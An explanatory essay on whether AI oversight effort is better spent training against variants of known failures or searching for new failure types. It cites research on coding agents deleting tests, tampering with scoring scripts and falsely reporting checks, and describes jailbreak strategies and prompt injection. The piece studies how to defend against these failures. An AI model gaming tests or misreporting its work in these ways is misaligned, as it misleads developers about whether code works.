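# Spending oversight effort on variants of known AI failures or on finding new failure types

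## Variants of a known failure, new failure types, and the budget they share

Developers of AI systems look for failures both before and after release. To repair a failure, a team often collects examples of the bad behaviour, trains the system to act differently in those situations, and tests it again. This work uses expert hours, labels and test sessions, which together make up the team's oversight budget. The budget rarely covers everything worth checking, so after finding a failure, the team must choose how to spend it. It can collect many close variants of the failure and train against them, or it can search breadth-first, which means looking for unrecorded kinds of failure before collecting more examples of any one kind.

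Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to do programming tasks, to fix a bug in a Python project. One of the project's automated tests keeps failing, and the agent deletes it. The test suite now passes, but the bug remains. Variants of this failure are the same act with different details. The agent might delete a Java test written for the JUnit framework or a JavaScript test written for Jest, or mark a test so that the framework skips it. A new failure type would be an agent that leaves the tests alone but falsely states in its closing report that it ran a security scan.

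Both halves of the example are plausible. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set up programming problems in which an agent could easily edit the test files or hardcode the expected answers. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the task). In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed the training runs of one of its own models and found test tampering in 3.69% of them. Another category, which included tampering with the scripts that run and score the tests, accounted for 8.25%. Test tampering did not seem to help, since runs with it passed 47% of the time, against 60% overall. The team attributes this to its hardened test environments, though agents may also tamper more when they are stuck.

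*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) annotated 435 reports from randomly sampled working sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Most such claims overstate success in a general way. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, only 13 misdescribed what the agent had done and 21 misdescribed the outcome of a check, so the imaginary security scan is a rare form of a common problem. *AgentSWE* (2026) provides a closer match. Of six unsupported reports it identified when agents built other agents from scratch, four vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

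### The find-and-fix loop

Teams follow roughly the same loop whether they focus on variants of known failures or on new failure types. The loop starts when a user complains, a red team (testers who play the attacker) succeeds in an attack, or an automated auditor finds a bad transcript. In the example, a developer reads the log and notices that a test is missing.

Someone must then judge whether the behaviour really was a failure, which is hard because deleting a test is sometimes right. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model repair tasks with a contradictory test added, so that no honest fix could make every test pass. In the first twelve runs, the instructions did not forbid editing tests. Labels based only on the log of the agent's actions marked nine of those runs as false claims of success, but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. A fair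 judgement therefore requires the report as well as the log. *DecepEval* (2026) gives its judge, a language model, the code and tests from before and after the agent's work, the full record of tool calls, and the results of hidden checks. The judge may find deception only where the record shows that the agent knew of the problem. Once people have written the rule for what counts as a failure, language models can do much of the judging. Gabor and colleagues found a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, but people still need to judge the ambiguous ones.

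Once the team has confirmed one case, it needs more. It can wait for them to turn up or have a language model write them, a technique called proliferation. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour and proposes hypotheses about what triggers it, each at most two changes away from an earlier hypothesis. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses, with 20 harmful queries per hypothesis, produce 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries for one failure. The agent writes an equal number of benign counterparts. These matter a great deal in the running example because a coding agent that learned never to touch a test file would be useless. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests.

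The next step is adversarial training, which means training on the inputs that made the system fail. The team can train the model itself or a guard classifier, a separate model that inspects inputs (or, for an agent, actions) and blocks the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues train the model and mix in a large amount of ordinary training data so that it keeps its other skills. Peng, Michael and colleagues got their best results in *Rapid Response* (2024) by training a guard.

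The last step is the retest. Some of its terms need defining because much of the evidence on this subject comes from security, where an attacker causes the failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety rules, such as a request for malware presented as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an AI agent reads, such as a line in a project's documentation that tells the coding agent to delete the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, calls this form "indirect" and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, and it depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The card's figure of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on one set of prompt injections estimates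 the chance that at least one of fifteen attacks succeeds, so it is not comparable with a rate per single attempt. The running example has no attacker, so the plain failure rate takes the place of the attack success rate.

Retesting on the training examples would prove very little, so the team holds some cases back. Suppose it trains on deleted tests in Python and Java, but not on deleted tests in Rust or on any false reports of security scans. The Rust cases are then a held-out variant, and the false reports are a held-out type. Researchers often call either kind of test out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even though the two kinds differ greatly. One of the attack strategies that Peng and colleagues study encodes harmful requests in a cipher. Their training data use the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the out-of-distribution test uses Morse code. Zhang and colleagues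 hold out hypotheses that differ markedly from the training ones, but all of them derive from the same original failure. Both are therefore tests on held-out variants. A good score on them shows that the fix covers more than the examples it learned from, but not whether it would help with a different type.

Zhang and colleagues write that a person typically had to identify the risk, define the desired behaviour and build the training data, often several times over. Their system automates this work from the first example onward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also let agents choose the training method. On ten failures, including deception and reward hacking, models trained with the best method the agents found outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour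 to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. This difference somewhat overstates the saving, because 2.4% of the agents' runs involved cheating and someone has to monitor them. In its own account of the work, Anthropic cautions that the audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks that define a failure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

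AI agents can also do some of the work of finding failures. Between rounds of training, the Qwen Team has a reviewing agent read recent runs for shortcuts that its monitor does not yet cover, and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. But that agent looks for only one broad kind of misconduct in one setting. Experts still seem hardest to replace in deciding that something nobody had thought of counts as a failure, and in working out how to recognise it next time. If so, finding one new type of failure can take more expert time than producing a thousand more variants of a known one.

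### When two failures are the same type

So far "type" has meant a group of failures thought to share a cause, so that one fix should cover them. The shared cause is an assumption and may be wrong.

Computer security makes a similar distinction in two public catalogues. The CWE lists classes of weakness, and the CVE lists individual flaws in specific products. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same two levels for AI flaws that are hard to repair, the attack class and each specific implementation. The paper also notes that the analogy is imperfect, because a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Without a fix, we can't define a type as the set of flaws that the fix repairs.

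The simplest way to group failures is by surface form, meaning what the agent visibly did. The Qwen Team's list of seven failures does this, with separate entries for tampering with tests and tampering with the scripts that run them. Under this grouping, a deleted test and a made-up security scan are two types. Grouping by harm puts them together, since both lead a developer to believe that unchecked or broken code is sound. *DecepEval* does something close to this. Its judge applies one definition of deception to reports that hide a defect behind a deleted test and to reports of checks that never took place.

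Grouping failures by cause would be the most useful, but causes are also the least understood. The two failures could plausibly share one. *SpecBench* (2026) argues that oversight of coding agents comes to rely solely on the automated test suite, and that an agent whose only feedback is whether tests pass can satisfy them without doing what the developer meant. An agent with a strong general drive to appear finished might delete a test in one task and invent a scan in another. OpenAI reasons similarly when it treats misleading reports as a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put task completion ahead of other safety considerations.

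However, overclaiming and test tampering can each occur without the other. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* confirmed 13 reports that claimed more than the agent had achieved, but its screen for tampering found no added skip markers and no case where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. In *Truthgate*, the nine agents that edited a test all admitted it. The two papers studied different models on different tasks, and the *Truthgate* agents had no instruction to leave the tests alone, so these results do not rule out a common cause. But a team still cannot infer one failure from the other.

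The remaining option is to group failures by fix, so that two failures belong to the same type if training against one removes the other. This definition is useful to engineers because it describes what they want to know, but it can't support a claim about generalization. Suppose a team trains a model against deleting Python tests. If the model also stops deleting Jest tests, then the two kinds of deletion are one type, and the training generalized within it. If the model keeps deleting Jest tests, then they were separate types all along, and the training still generalized within its own type. "Training on variants generalizes within the type" is true either way, because the result of the experiment determines what counts as a type.

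A fair test has to define the failure types in advance and on other grounds. It then keeps at least one whole type out of training and reports the result for that type, even if nothing changed. People can draw such boundaries with reasonable consistency. In Yang and colleagues' study, two authors independently sorted claims into eleven subtypes, and their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest subtype scored 0.655, so a fair number of borderline cases could be classified either way. Chen and colleagues also defined their ten failures beforehand, each by a description of behaviour, with the benchmarks chosen before the agents began work. But their hidden benchmark measures the same failure that the agents had trained against, so it tests held-out variants.

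The number of known failure types also depends on how finely failures are sorted. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11, to be more comprehensive. That change would nearly double a count of failure types on record, even if no model behaved differently.

### Three goals for the same hours

Teams also disagree about how to spend their hours because they have different goals. One goal is to lower the failure rate. For that, a team works on common failures, gathers variants of them and trains on them. The Qwen Team's monitor did this and cut the share of runs it flagged from 37.76% to 1.31%, averaged over three benchmarks. But the monitor flags only the shortcuts on its list, so the 1.31% doesn't measure any that are missing from the list.

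If the goal is to learn what failures exist, a second deleted test adds very little, and a strange transcript is much more useful. The team should look where failures are common, even if that gives a lopsided picture. Yang and colleagues built their eleven subtypes from cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded the point. This is an efficient way to collect different kinds of false report but a poor way to estimate how common they are, so for the 37.24% figure they drew a fresh random sample and annotated it separately.

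Measuring how safe a system is requires that second kind of sample, which must be kept out of training. Tests built to provoke failures can't provide this measurement. OpenAI says that it picked the tasks in its own test for false reports in coding to elicit dishonesty, and that the rates should not match those in ordinary use. Showing that failures are rare also takes many runs. *Truthgate* recorded no hidden failures in 36 runs, which shows only that the true rate was probably below about 8%. By the same arithmetic, a bound of 1% takes roughly 300 runs without a single failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each run, that is 50 hours of work, and if no run fails, it yields no new failure type and no failure to train on. The bound also holds only for situations like the ones sampled, as OpenAI notes about its own tests in which Astra did nothing wrong.

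A team that divides its budget by expected harm, roughly a failure's frequency times the damage it does, has to spend some of those hours anyway, because it cannot estimate frequency from examples it selected for being failures.

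## The case for collecting variants of a known failure

Working on a known failure addresses a problem that certainly exists, while searching for new failure types may turn up nothing to fix. A team working on a known failure can also measure its progress and stop once the failure rate is low enough. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, aimed for a failure rate below 5% with no more than a 1% loss on tests of general ability.

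Collecting variants also helps if the system has attackers, because attackers tend to take an attack that worked, change it a little and try again. A recorded failure is therefore a fair guide to what they will try next.

A team might want hundreds of variants to train on because a single confirmed example does not make clear what was wrong with it.

### What one example leaves open

Suppose the developers train the model on a single transcript, marked as bad, in which the coding agent deleted a failing test. The project was in Python, the agent used a shell command, the test sat in a folder called "tests", the deletion came late in a long session, and the developer had mentioned a deadline. The deletion also hid a bug that the agent had not fixed. Only the hidden bug made the deletion wrong, but a rule forbidding actions with any combination of these six features would fit the example. There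 are 2⁶ = 64 such rules, including one that requires no features and so forbids everything, and the example gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Variants reduce that number. Deleting a test to hide a bug is just as bad in Java, so a Java variant eliminates every rule that mentions Python, which is half of them. Four more variants, each lacking one of the other incidental features, leave two rules: forbid deletions that hide a bug, and forbid everything. A single benign counterpart eliminates the second rule. If a developer asks the agent to remove the tests for a function that no longer exists, the agent is right to do so.

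In this toy case, the number of examples hardly matters. One variant that differs in all five incidental features is as useful as five variants that each change one, and a thousand copies that keep all five are useless. In real training, a neural network learns some patterns more readily than others rather than eliminating rules from a list one by one, and nobody can write down in advance all the features it might learn. A team therefore can't design the perfect half-dozen examples, so in practice it generates hundreds and relies on them to differ in ways it hadn't thought of.

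### Rapid Response

Peng and colleagues, who coined the term proliferation, turned this into a method for defending against jailbreaks. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on similar attacks against image classifiers had made little progress. They therefore proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking the whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack.

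They tested the idea on six published attack strategies. For each, they prepared attacks of the original kind and a separate set of altered attacks, which they kept out of the defence's training data.

| Strategy | Original form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a request until it works | The rewritten request also has translated or misspelled words |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
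| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The prompt also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | A long prompt shows many examples of compliance | The prompt shows more examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation works up to the request by steps | The user's messages are in code |
| Cipher | The request is in code | The request is in a different code |

The tests used GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each protected by a guard classifier. For each jailbreak strategy, another language model received an observed jailbreak, summarized how it worked, and wrote similar ones for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The training and test sets contained different harmful requests, so even the test on unaltered strategies required the defence to carry over to new requests.

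The researchers compared five ways of using this material. In the first, a language model wrote regular expressions, text patterns that a filter can match and block. The embedding method converted each prompt into numbers that roughly represent its meaning, then trained a simple classifier on them. A "few-shot" guard received the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. The defence-prompt method appended a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's message. Guard fine-tuning further trained the guard classifier on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

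Guard fine-tuning was the most effective defence. With just one observed jailbreak per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. Most of the defences improved further with more observed examples.

The regular expressions, which can only match wording, achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on attacks of the kind already seen, using one example per strategy. But they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than guard fine-tuning did, although both had the same variants to work from. Variants can help a defence detect more than familiar wording only if it can learn more general patterns, which a text filter mostly cannot do.

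A follow-up experiment comes closest to testing the argument about single examples. Peng and colleagues varied the number of proliferation attempts from zero to 1,000 per strategy, repeating material as needed to keep every training set the same size. With no proliferation, the guard trained on only one jailbreak per strategy, and the average attack success rate across original and altered attacks was 12%. With 1,000 attempts, it was about 1.3%. Because the training sets were the same size, the roughly ninefold difference must come from the variety of the data.

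The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less consistently. Using the strongest model (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) lowered the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, but the rate did not fall steadily with model size, and the other defences barely benefited. The variants did not need to be very good either. Many failed to reproduce the original attack, and one encoded message decoded to a muddled question with no usable attack in it. The training sets contained roughly 1,000 variants per strategy, which suggests that nobody filtered out the failed ones. This result is attractive for a team short of expert hours, because an expert can confirm one case and a mid-sized model can write the variants.

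The result covers only held-out variants of known attacks, and some of the alterations were slight, such as adding more examples to a many-shot prompt. Testing on a held-out type would mean training on five strategies and attacking with the sixth, a comparison the benchmark does not include.

The researchers also generated the test attacks from fixed recipes, and nobody studied the updated guard to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the defence may be able to exploit its peculiarities. The reduction could therefore be much smaller than 15-fold against someone who probes the defence for a week.

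The researchers also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's output, and they expect the approach to work best where a single failure does little harm. The effect on ordinary users looked small, since refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of chats, and the researchers note that the guard may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, is now more than two years old.

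### A3, from one report to a repaired model

A3, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built in the Anthropic Fellows Program, can also repair failures that involve no attacker. They tested it on two of these, sycophancy and taking sides on political questions, and on "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one request. Sycophancy in their data mostly meant dropping a correct answer because the user objected.

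Before proposing a new hypothesis about what triggers the failure, the agent checks how often the earlier ones made the model fail and how often the model wrongly refused their benign counterparts. Each hypothesis differs only slightly from the last, so the results can show which features of the original report mattered. This is similar to eliminating rules in the toy example, except that the agent has to guess the features as it goes.

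In the harmful conversations for sycophancy, the model's first answer is right, the user objects, and the model should keep its answer. In the benign ones, the first answer is wrong, and the model should accept the user's correction.

The agent then splits the hypotheses into about 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% held out. Over 30 rounds it adjusts the training settings, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary training data. On the held-out sycophancy hypotheses, the retrained Qwen-2.5-7B model failed 5.3% of the time, just above the 5% target, and was wrongly stubborn 1.1% of the time. A lighter version of A3, which puts 20 chosen examples in the prompt instead of retraining, failed 35% of the time on the same set.

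Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method for nesting jailbreaks. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that provoked the worst responses, and trained on corrected answers. The resulting model still failed on 19% of the validation queries and 12.7% of the held-out ones. The researchers think A3 performed better because it uses earlier results to choose new variants and reweights them during training. If they are right, a team collecting variants should put some effort into choosing them, because gathering many of the most damaging examples works less well.

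The model failed less often on the held-out hypotheses, which were supposed to be unlike its training data, so they were not the harder test, at least for this method. The held-out set was also only a tenth of the hypotheses. That is five or six hypotheses with 100 to 120 harmful queries in total, so a rate like 5.3% could be off by several percentage points through chance alone.

Benchmarks written by other researchers provide a better check. On an existing sycophancy test, where lower is better, the retrained model's score fell from 68% to 42%. On a test of political neutrality, where higher is better, its score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within their margins of error. These gains outside the agent's own data count in favour of the method. Still, 42% is far above the 5.3% on A3's own held-out variants. The two tests measure sycophancy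 differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if A3's variants covered only part of what others mean by sycophancy. A team that looked only at its own held-out variants might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Training on variants from another source can make a failure worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on an older sycophancy dataset, it became more sycophantic on both their own tests and the external benchmark. They conclude that A3's data are more comprehensive. The comparison is a little unfair to the older dataset, because they used training settings they had tuned for A3's data.

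A3 was much less successful on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost its general abilities during retraining. With the settings that had worked for a simpler mix of data on Qwen, its score on one general test fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85% of the training data to ordinary material and only 15% to the repair, and the sycophancy rate fell by just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the safety data into a model's general training from the start, instead of retraining a finished model. Repairs would then be slower, since a developer would have to wait for the next round of general training or redo part of the last one. The case for collecting variants would still hold, because they would be the data to mix in.

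### Software flaws that came back

The claim that attackers return to known weaknesses has better evidence in software security than in AI, because security researchers have counted how often it happens. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Project Zero, a Google research team that tries to make such attacks harder, began checking how many zero-days were variants of publicly known flaws.

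Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to already disclosed flaws. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 such cases among 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) put the count for all of 2022 at 17 of 41, and 8 of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. Beer (2022), writing for Project Zero, considers the figure for the first half of 2022 consistent with attackers taking "the path of least resistance".

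The individual cases show how little work a variant can take. Google's analysts attributed four attacks on Internet Explorer within about two years to the same attacker. All four exploited the same kind of flaw in the same way. The browser's old script engine failed to track certain variables when it cleaned up memory. Microsoft's patches closed particular routes to the flaw, and the attacker found another. One patch did not even stop the demonstration attack it was supposed to block. Three months after the fourth flaw came to light, Microsoft had to patch a fifth of the same kind.

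A flaw in FreeType, a library that displays fonts, shows more exactly how a fix can block a reported example without addressing its cause. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that an image with very large dimensions could make the library set aside too little memory and then write past the end of it. The developers added a check that rejected oversized images. But the check ran after the library had shortened the width and height from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which can turn a number too large for 16 bits into a small one. In 2020 attackers used this to get past the check. The developers then moved the check a few lines earlier, so that it applied to the original numbers. As Stone points out, a check on those numbers in 2014 would have prevented both attacks. Either check would have stopped the image reported in 2014, but testing one variant with slightly different dimensions would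 have shown that the first check was inadequate.

Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and comprehensive if it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Vendors' patches are often neither, because they block only the path the reported attack took. A fix that stops a coding agent from deleting Python tests but not Java ones has the same problem.

However, security engineers and AI developers use variants differently. Engineers usually begin by working out the root cause, which Stone describes as generally a prerequisite for finding variants, and then look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Developers can seldom trace a language model's behaviour to anything as definite as a faulty line of code, so in proliferation they have to use variants in place of an understanding of the cause. The software record therefore supports the claims that narrow fixes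 are common and that attackers exploit them, but it offers no evidence that training on a thousand generated examples produces a broad fix. The case for that claim depends on experiments like those of Peng and Zhang.

Google lists four possible reasons for the rise from a quarter to over 40% and suspects a combination. Attackers may be using more variants, and vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. But defenders may also have become better at recognizing variants or at detecting attacks that use them, and either would raise the count even if attackers did nothing differently. A few of the cases are also uncertain. For example, Stone doubts that attackers ever exploited the Firefox flaw, one of the six from 2020.

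At least two of the 17 variants from 2022 came back because later changes to the software undid patches that had worked. Retraining a model for some other purpose can also undo a repair, and testing the model on a stored set of variants is the obvious way to notice. A team therefore has a reason to keep its variants after the repair is done, which takes very little expert time.

Fixing a flaw can also protect against attackers other than the one who prompted the fix. Google reports that attackers and researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently, so fixing one is more likely to break somebody else's attack. Google can't measure how often this happens and relies partly on conversations with researchers on both sides. If people who attack AI systems also tend to find the same jailbreaks independently, a known jailbreak deserves more attention than the number of people caught using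 it would suggest.

Even in 2022, though, 24 of the 41 zero-days had no identified predecessor, so preventing every variant would still have left attackers with more than half of the zero-days they used. The newest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and sorts them by product, attacker and kind of flaw, but doesn't give the share that were variants. Many were still familiar kinds of flaw. Memory-handling errors accounted for roughly 35%, and missing input checks were common in security and networking products.

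The review also describes how browser makers went beyond individual flaws and introduced protections that make whole classes of flaw harder to exploit. By 2025, browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the protections work, although they add that attackers have become better at hiding. However, the yearly total of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. Operating systems grew from 33% of the total in 2023 to 44% in 2025, and business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Attackers who found browsers too difficult seem to have moved to targets with weaker defences.

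## The case for searching for failure types not yet seen

Peng and colleagues trained their guard on examples of six attack strategies and did not test it on a seventh. Similarly, a team has no training examples or tests for a failure type missing from its records, so its only protection is whatever happens to carry over from work on other failures.

Each further variant of a known failure is worth less. In that experiment, training cut the average success rate of those six attack strategies to about 1.3%, so even a perfect guard could have lowered it by only another 1.3 percentage points. A new strategy, however, might still work most of the time.

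A team may not notice a failure type it hasn't seen before, because its checks cover only the types it already knows about. Suppose a coding agent fails in 2% of sessions. In half of these failures it deletes a test, and in the other half it reports a security scan it never ran, which nobody has thought to check for. The team trains against deleted tests until they fall from 1% of sessions to 0.05%. The team measures a 95% improvement, but the real failure rate has only fallen from 2% to 1.05%, and further work on deleted tests can't bring it below 1%.

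*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that the failures developers look for often differ systematically from the ones that appear after release. Its examples of what developers miss include trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model), jailbreaks in rarely used languages, and events too rare to appear in tests. Casper and colleagues also found that training an image classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs, a known type of attack, usually made it more vulnerable to a set of 18 other attacks. Earlier researchers had found that such training could help against the same set.

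### Ten failure types or ten thousand

How much a search for new failure types can achieve depends on how many there are and how rare each one is. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument about self-driving cars in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. He uses "heavy tail" to mean a huge number of rare events that are together too common to ignore. In his short summary of the paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that if surprises on the road follow this pattern, simply driving the cars and fixing each failure may never make them acceptably safe.

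Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes a hypothetical car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and see about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the test reveals about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

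The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose two agents each fail once in 1,000 sessions, but one has ten equally common failure types and the other has 10,000. Assume every fix works perfectly and breaks nothing else.

| | Agent with 10 types | Agent with 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each type | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 1 in 10 million sessions |
| Failures that one fix removes | 10% | 0.01% |
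| Fixes needed to halve the failure rate | 5 | 5,000 |
| Types that appear in a million sessions | All 10 | About 950 |
| Failures removed by fixing all of those | All | About 9.5% |

Breadth-first search works very well on the agent with ten failure types. The team needs about 29,000 sessions on average to see all ten. If it spent the same time perfecting its defence against one type, it could remove at most a tenth of the failures.

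With 10,000 types, finding and fixing a new type can remove only 0.01% of failures, the same as collecting variants of a known one. At an hour of expert time per type, halving the failure rate would take 5,000 hours. The search would also look more productive than it was, because about 950 of the 1,000 failures in the first million sessions would be of a new type. For the agent with ten types, 990 of the 1,000 would be repeats. A steady supply of new types is therefore a poor measure of progress, since it may mean that many rare types remain.

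Assuming perfect fixes is also generous. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so developers who rely on road testing alone would have to restart the count of test miles after every change. For the agent with 10,000 failure types, each fix prevents one failure per 10 million sessions. If a fix also causes one new failure per 5 million sessions, it makes the agent less safe, and no practical test would detect this.

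Most real systems probably have some common failures and a tail of rare ones. Suppose ten common types cause half of an agent's failures and 10,000 rare types cause the other half. Fixing the ten common types halves the failure rate, but fixing ten rare types after that removes only 0.1% of the remaining failures. This is the ceiling in Koopman's title. A team that had just fixed the common types could reasonably but wrongly expect the next ten fixes to help as much.

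Koopman's figures are illustrative, and his slide showing the distribution has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". By 2026 he was more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that self-driving companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realized there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He gives no count, however, and an AI agent that edits code may have a shorter or longer tail of rare cases than a car.

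### Fixes that cover many types

One reason to expect a long tail is that ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns it round. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these situations.

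Fourteen features that can each be present or absent make 16,384 combinations, so 10,000 rare failures could all be different combinations of the same few features. If they are, a fix aimed at one feature might remove thousands of them. That would mean the 10,000 "types" had been divided too finely.

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, build their case on fixes of this kind. They compare two policies in a simple mathematical model. The system starts with M situations that it can't handle, and in each round it meets one of the M at random. Under the first policy, developers patch that situation alone and succeed with probability p. Under the second, they divide the situations into K equal groups and try to fix the whole group, which works with a lower probability, r. The average number of rounds needed to fix everything is:

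- Patching one situation at a time: (M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)
- Fixing whole groups: (K / r) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

The sums come from the coupon collector's problem, about how long it takes to complete a set of cards by buying random packets. The last card takes the longest because almost every packet contains one the collector already has. Similarly, when only one unfixed situation remains, it comes up on average once in M rounds.

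Assume that the agent's 10,000 types fall into 100 groups of 100. If a single patch works half the time and a group fix works only one time in 20, the formulas give about 196,000 rounds for patching and about 10,400 for group fixes. A group fix would have to be nearly 190 times less likely to succeed than a patch for the two approaches to take equally long.

However, the model's most important assumption is how often a group fix succeeds, a probability that Chang and colleagues chose instead of measuring. A successful fix removes all 100 types, including 99 that the team may never have seen. They accept that the advantage dwindles if failures do not form meaningful groups. They also think patching may be good enough if there are few possible errors, and they recommend it for emergencies.

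Chang and colleagues' main example is also rather weak. In 2023 a car using a driver-assistance system hit a parked fire engine in a fatal crash, and in 2025 a car from the same maker failed to deal properly with a stopped school bus. They argue that the maker had probably fixed the fire engine problem without teaching the system the general rule, which is to stop for public service vehicles when people may be nearby. But they infer that fix from a lack of reported crashes with fire engines, and the headline they cite for the school bus is about a car knocking down child-sized dummies. The headlines also refer to different products, Autopilot in 2023 and FSD in 2025.

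Waymo's trouble with school buses is a better-documented warning about fixes in general. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that when a single neural network learns the whole driving task, developers struggle to identify which training data will change an unwanted behavior. If a fix can fail on the case that prompted it, a team has little reason to assume that a broader fix will work.

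When rare failures have nothing in common, a team may do better to spend its hours on protection that does not depend on finding them. Koopman wants cars to detect when they encounter something unexpected, and robotaxi companies already have remote staff who help when a car signals uncertainty. That arrangement fails if the car does not detect that it needs help, a serious problem because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black suggest monitoring near misses closely and responding before a similar case causes a loss, although they note that several rare cases might occur together. Casper and colleagues, who consider an exhaustive search of possible inputs impractical, disturb the model's internal state during training, which requires no examples of the failure.

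### What a new find is worth

A team that decides to search for new failure types needs a way to value what it finds. If every failure counts equally, the easiest way to score well is to keep looking where it found the last one.

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) studies this problem in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It uses "unknown unknown" for a mistake that the classifier makes with high confidence, so its output gives no sign of a problem. A person can check the classifier's answer for any input, but can make only a fixed number of checks. An earlier method by Lakkaraju and colleagues awarded one point for each mistake found. It divided the inputs into clusters and learned which ones contained the most mistakes, so it tended to keep searching the same clusters.

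Bansal and Weld instead value the whole set of discovered mistakes by how well it covers the inputs that users are likely to submit:

U = Σ c(x) × max sim(x, q)

The sum is over every input x in a test set of the classifier's confident predictions, and c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x. The similarity, sim(x, q), is 1 when x and q are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The maximum is over all the mistakes q found so far, so only the known mistake most similar to x affects the term for x. If nobody has found a mistake yet, U is 0.

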